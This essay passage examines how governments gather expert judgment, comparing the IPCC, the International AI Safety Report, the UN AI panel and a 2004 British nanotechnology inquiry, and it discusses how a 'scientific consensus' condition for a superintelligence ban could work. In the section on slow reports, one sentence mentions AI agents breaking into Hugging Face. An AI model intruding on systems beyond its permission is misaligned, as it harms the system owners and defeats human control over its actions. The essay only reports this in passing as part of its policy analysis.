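A government that wants to know what experts think can ask them. The best-known arrangement for doing this is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Its authors do no new research. They assess the published literature and describe their findings in a fixed vocabulary, in roughly these steps:

1. They judge the evidence for a finding by its type, amount, quality and consistency, and call it limited, medium or robust.
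2. They judge how far the studies agree, and call the agreement low, medium or high.
3. They combine the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. There is no formula for this, but more evidence and more agreement should mean more confidence.
4. If they are confident enough and the evidence allows a number, they add a term for likelihood.

Each term for likelihood has a fixed meaning:

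| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Because the IPCC keeps the same vocabulary, outsiders can follow changes in expert judgment. In 2001 it judged that greenhouse gases were "likely" to have caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007. In 2013 it judged human influence "extremely likely" to be the main cause, using an additional term that means a probability of at least 95%. In 2021 it called human influence on warming "unequivocal". Newspaper coverage over the same years could not have shown this change as clearly.

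David Budescu and colleagues found that many readers take the IPCC's phrase "very likely" to mean a probability well below 90%, and that printing the numbers beside the words helps. The IPCC also judges agreement from studies and does not count how many scientists hold a view. An assessment of AI catastrophe that followed these rules would probably report limited evidence and low agreement, and would give no probability. Readers would still need a survey to learn researchers' estimates.

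The IPCC's 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors, cited more than 14,000 works and received more than 78,000 review comments. Governments then approved the summary line by line, though the authors could refuse any wording that their chapters didn't support.

### Two panels on AI

The International AI Safety Report is the closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment for AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The writers keep control of the text, though, and governments don't approve it line by line.

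On contested questions, such as how likely people are to lose control of AI, the writers describe the range of views and the gaps in the evidence. They have no equivalent of the IPCC's fixed scale, and they don't say how many experts hold each view. A reader who learns that experts disagree can't tell whether the split is 50 to 50 or 95 to 5, so a careful official report can leave the same false impression as a newspaper story that quotes one person from each side. The writers could easily fix this by asking all the contributors to answer a few questions anonymously and publishing the results.

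The United Nations panel, whose July 2026 report warned that AI's progress "may" lead to catastrophe, has the broader job of assessing existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025. It must produce a summary every year for a meeting of governments, and the summary may inform policy but not recommend any. The forty members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against.

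The panel's rules allow no more than two members from any one country or employer. This keeps American companies from dominating it and includes countries that will be affected by AI but won't build it. But leading AI researchers are concentrated in a few countries, so a panel that represents the world can't also represent the field. A balance of nationalities also doesn't ensure a balance of opinions, and outsiders would most like to know what the members thought before they were appointed.

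Even a randomly chosen panel would give only a rough estimate of how many researchers hold a view. If exactly half of a large field held it, the share on a random panel of 40 would usually fall between 35% and 65%. A panel is more useful for explaining the reasons behind a view, because its members read the evidence and argue about it, which survey respondents seldom do. Policymakers still need a survey to estimate how many researchers hold the view.

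### Slow reports and cautious wording

The IPCC publishes a full assessment every six to eight years, which would be too slow for AI. The AI safety report comes out about once a year, with two short updates added in late 2025 because a year between editions was already too long. Even so, the February 2026 edition came out five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it could not cover that incident.

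A standing panel could be much faster. Since 2012 the University of Chicago has asked several dozen prominent economists how strongly they agree with short statements and how confident they are, and it publishes each answer with the economist's name. A government could do the same with AI researchers and have results within days of an incident. Publishing names would make researchers accountable for their answers, but it would also bring back the pressure that keeps some of them quiet. The organisers would still have to decide whom to invite, but outsiders could see the whole list, including the people who didn't reply.

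Panels also tend towards wording that nobody will object to. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out faster changes in the flow of the ice sheets because the panel couldn't agree on how to estimate them. Readers who looked only at the range missed a major worry. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists more often understate than exaggerate, because they fear looking alarmist. Governments can also make the message less clear. In 2014 they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from an IPCC summary, although the material stayed in the longer report.

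This bias doesn't have to run in the same direction for AI. A panel that includes many safety researchers could settle on an alarming "may" as easily as a cautious panel could settle on "uncertain". Collecting separate anonymous ratings, as the 2026 Delphi study did, addresses both cases because panelists don't have to agree on wording.

### The grey goo report

Britain has already asked experts about a technology that some people feared would destroy the world. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that could copy themselves and, if they escaped, might consume every living thing. The idea became known as grey goo. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, repeated the warning in a widely read magazine article in 2000, and Michael Crichton published a thriller about it in 2002. In spring 2003, British newspapers reported that Prince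 Charles was worried about grey goo, though he later denied using the phrase.

In June 2003 the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. The timing suggests the headlines played a part. But a campaign group had also called for a moratorium that year, and ministers had just been through a difficult public argument over genetically modified food, so the prince's role may not have been decisive.

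Ann Dowling, a Cambridge engineer, led a working group that included members from outside science and engineering. It took written and oral evidence, held workshops and commissioned a poll, which found that only 29% of people had heard of nanotechnology. The report came out in July 2004, thirteen months after the request. The group dealt with grey goo in an annex. It found no evidence that anyone could build self-replicating machines of this kind in the foreseeable future, and thought that regulators needn't worry about them. Drexler himself had co-written a paper that year arguing that nobody would need to build such machines.

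The group was much more concerned about nanoparticles and nanotubes, which had received less publicity. Manufacturers were already making them, and little was known about what they did to lungs or soil. The group wanted a dedicated research programme and wanted regulators to treat these materials as new substances. The government accepted many of the recommendations but put little money into the research, and its own scientific advisers criticised it for this in 2007.

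An official inquiry was therefore able to tell ministers whether specialists shared the famous fear or the obscure one. Grey goo was an easier case than AI, because hardly any specialist expected it and nobody was trying to build it. Several companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, and many AI researchers take the danger seriously, so an inquiry into AI could not dismiss the fear in an annex. It could still say which dangers specialists worry about most and why.

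### Consensus as a legal condition

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 demands a ban that would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. Agreement among scientists would therefore help determine what is legal, a much larger role than experts have in most policy debates, where they advise and politicians decide.

Even a careful reader can misread the open letter's condition for lifting its proposed ban on superintelligent AI. CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* describes the condition as a scientific consensus that the technology can be created both safely and in a way the public supports. Under that wording, scientists would have to certify public opinion. Pollsters can measure public support, but no existing body has the job of certifying a scientific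 consensus about AI.

American food law shows what can happen when a consensus has legal force. Since 1958 a manufacturer has been able to add a substance to food without the Food and Drug Administration's approval if qualified experts generally recognise it as safe. The experts needn't be unanimous, but a serious dispute among them is enough to fail the test. The weakness is in who decides. Manufacturers may judge for themselves whether a substance passes, and when Neltner and colleagues (2013) examined 451 such judgments that companies had reported to the agency, they found that none came from independently chosen experts:

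| Who assessed the substance's safety | Share |
|---|---|
| A panel chosen by the manufacturer or its consultants | 64% |
| An employee of the manufacturer | 22% |
| An employee of a consulting firm the manufacturer had hired | 13% |

A law on superintelligence would need to keep AI companies, and presumably their opponents, from choosing the experts. The United Nations panel, a group of national academies or the advisory board proposed in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could choose them instead. Any of these bodies would have to decide whether to count machine-learning researchers, safety researchers or both as experts, and the two groups' average opinions are far apart.

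Setting a threshold would be just as hard. Suppose a law treated superintelligence as safe once most AI researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster below 10%. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 49% and 62% of researchers did so, depending on the wording of the question. The wording would have decided whether the field met the threshold, and few people would call a 9% chance of extinction safe. If the law instead required 90% of researchers to put the chance below 1%, the field would have fallen far short. Those researchers were answering about AI in general, while a certifying body would be asking about a particular system and would have test results. But it would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable and what share of experts must agree that the system meets that standard, and science can't settle either question.

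Experts' answers would also become less reliable once so much depended on them. A researcher whose employer stands to make billions from a "yes" has a reason to say yes, and one who never wants superintelligence to exist has a reason to keep saying no. Anonymity protects honest experts from pressure, but it also makes strategic answers harder to detect.

Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI policy, made a more basic objection soon after the Statement came out. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the Statement, describes the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball thought people would not enjoy signing any workable version of the policy. In his view, stopping every country from building superintelligence would take a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, which would be worse. He also didn't see how research could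 continue under a rule against building a system until it has been shown to be safe, since much of the evidence about safety comes from building and testing systems.

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to carry out. The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent as a way to show that people care, and said detailed plans can follow. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and reads the condition as a demand to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

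These replies justify signing the Statement, but they don't answer Ball's question about how the condition would operate, because a court can't enforce an intention. Sanders seems to have run into the same difficulty. The findings of his March 2026 bill quote the demand for a scientific consensus, but the moratorium would end when Congress passes certain laws, whatever scientists think.

Ball told the others that he would have stayed silent if the Statement had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed it, because he had assumed the drafters added the condition to win over people like Ball. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act makes the ban permanent and unconditional, which removes the need to certify a consensus on safety. Someone would still have to decide whether a given system counts as superintelligent,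 and experts could disagree about that too.
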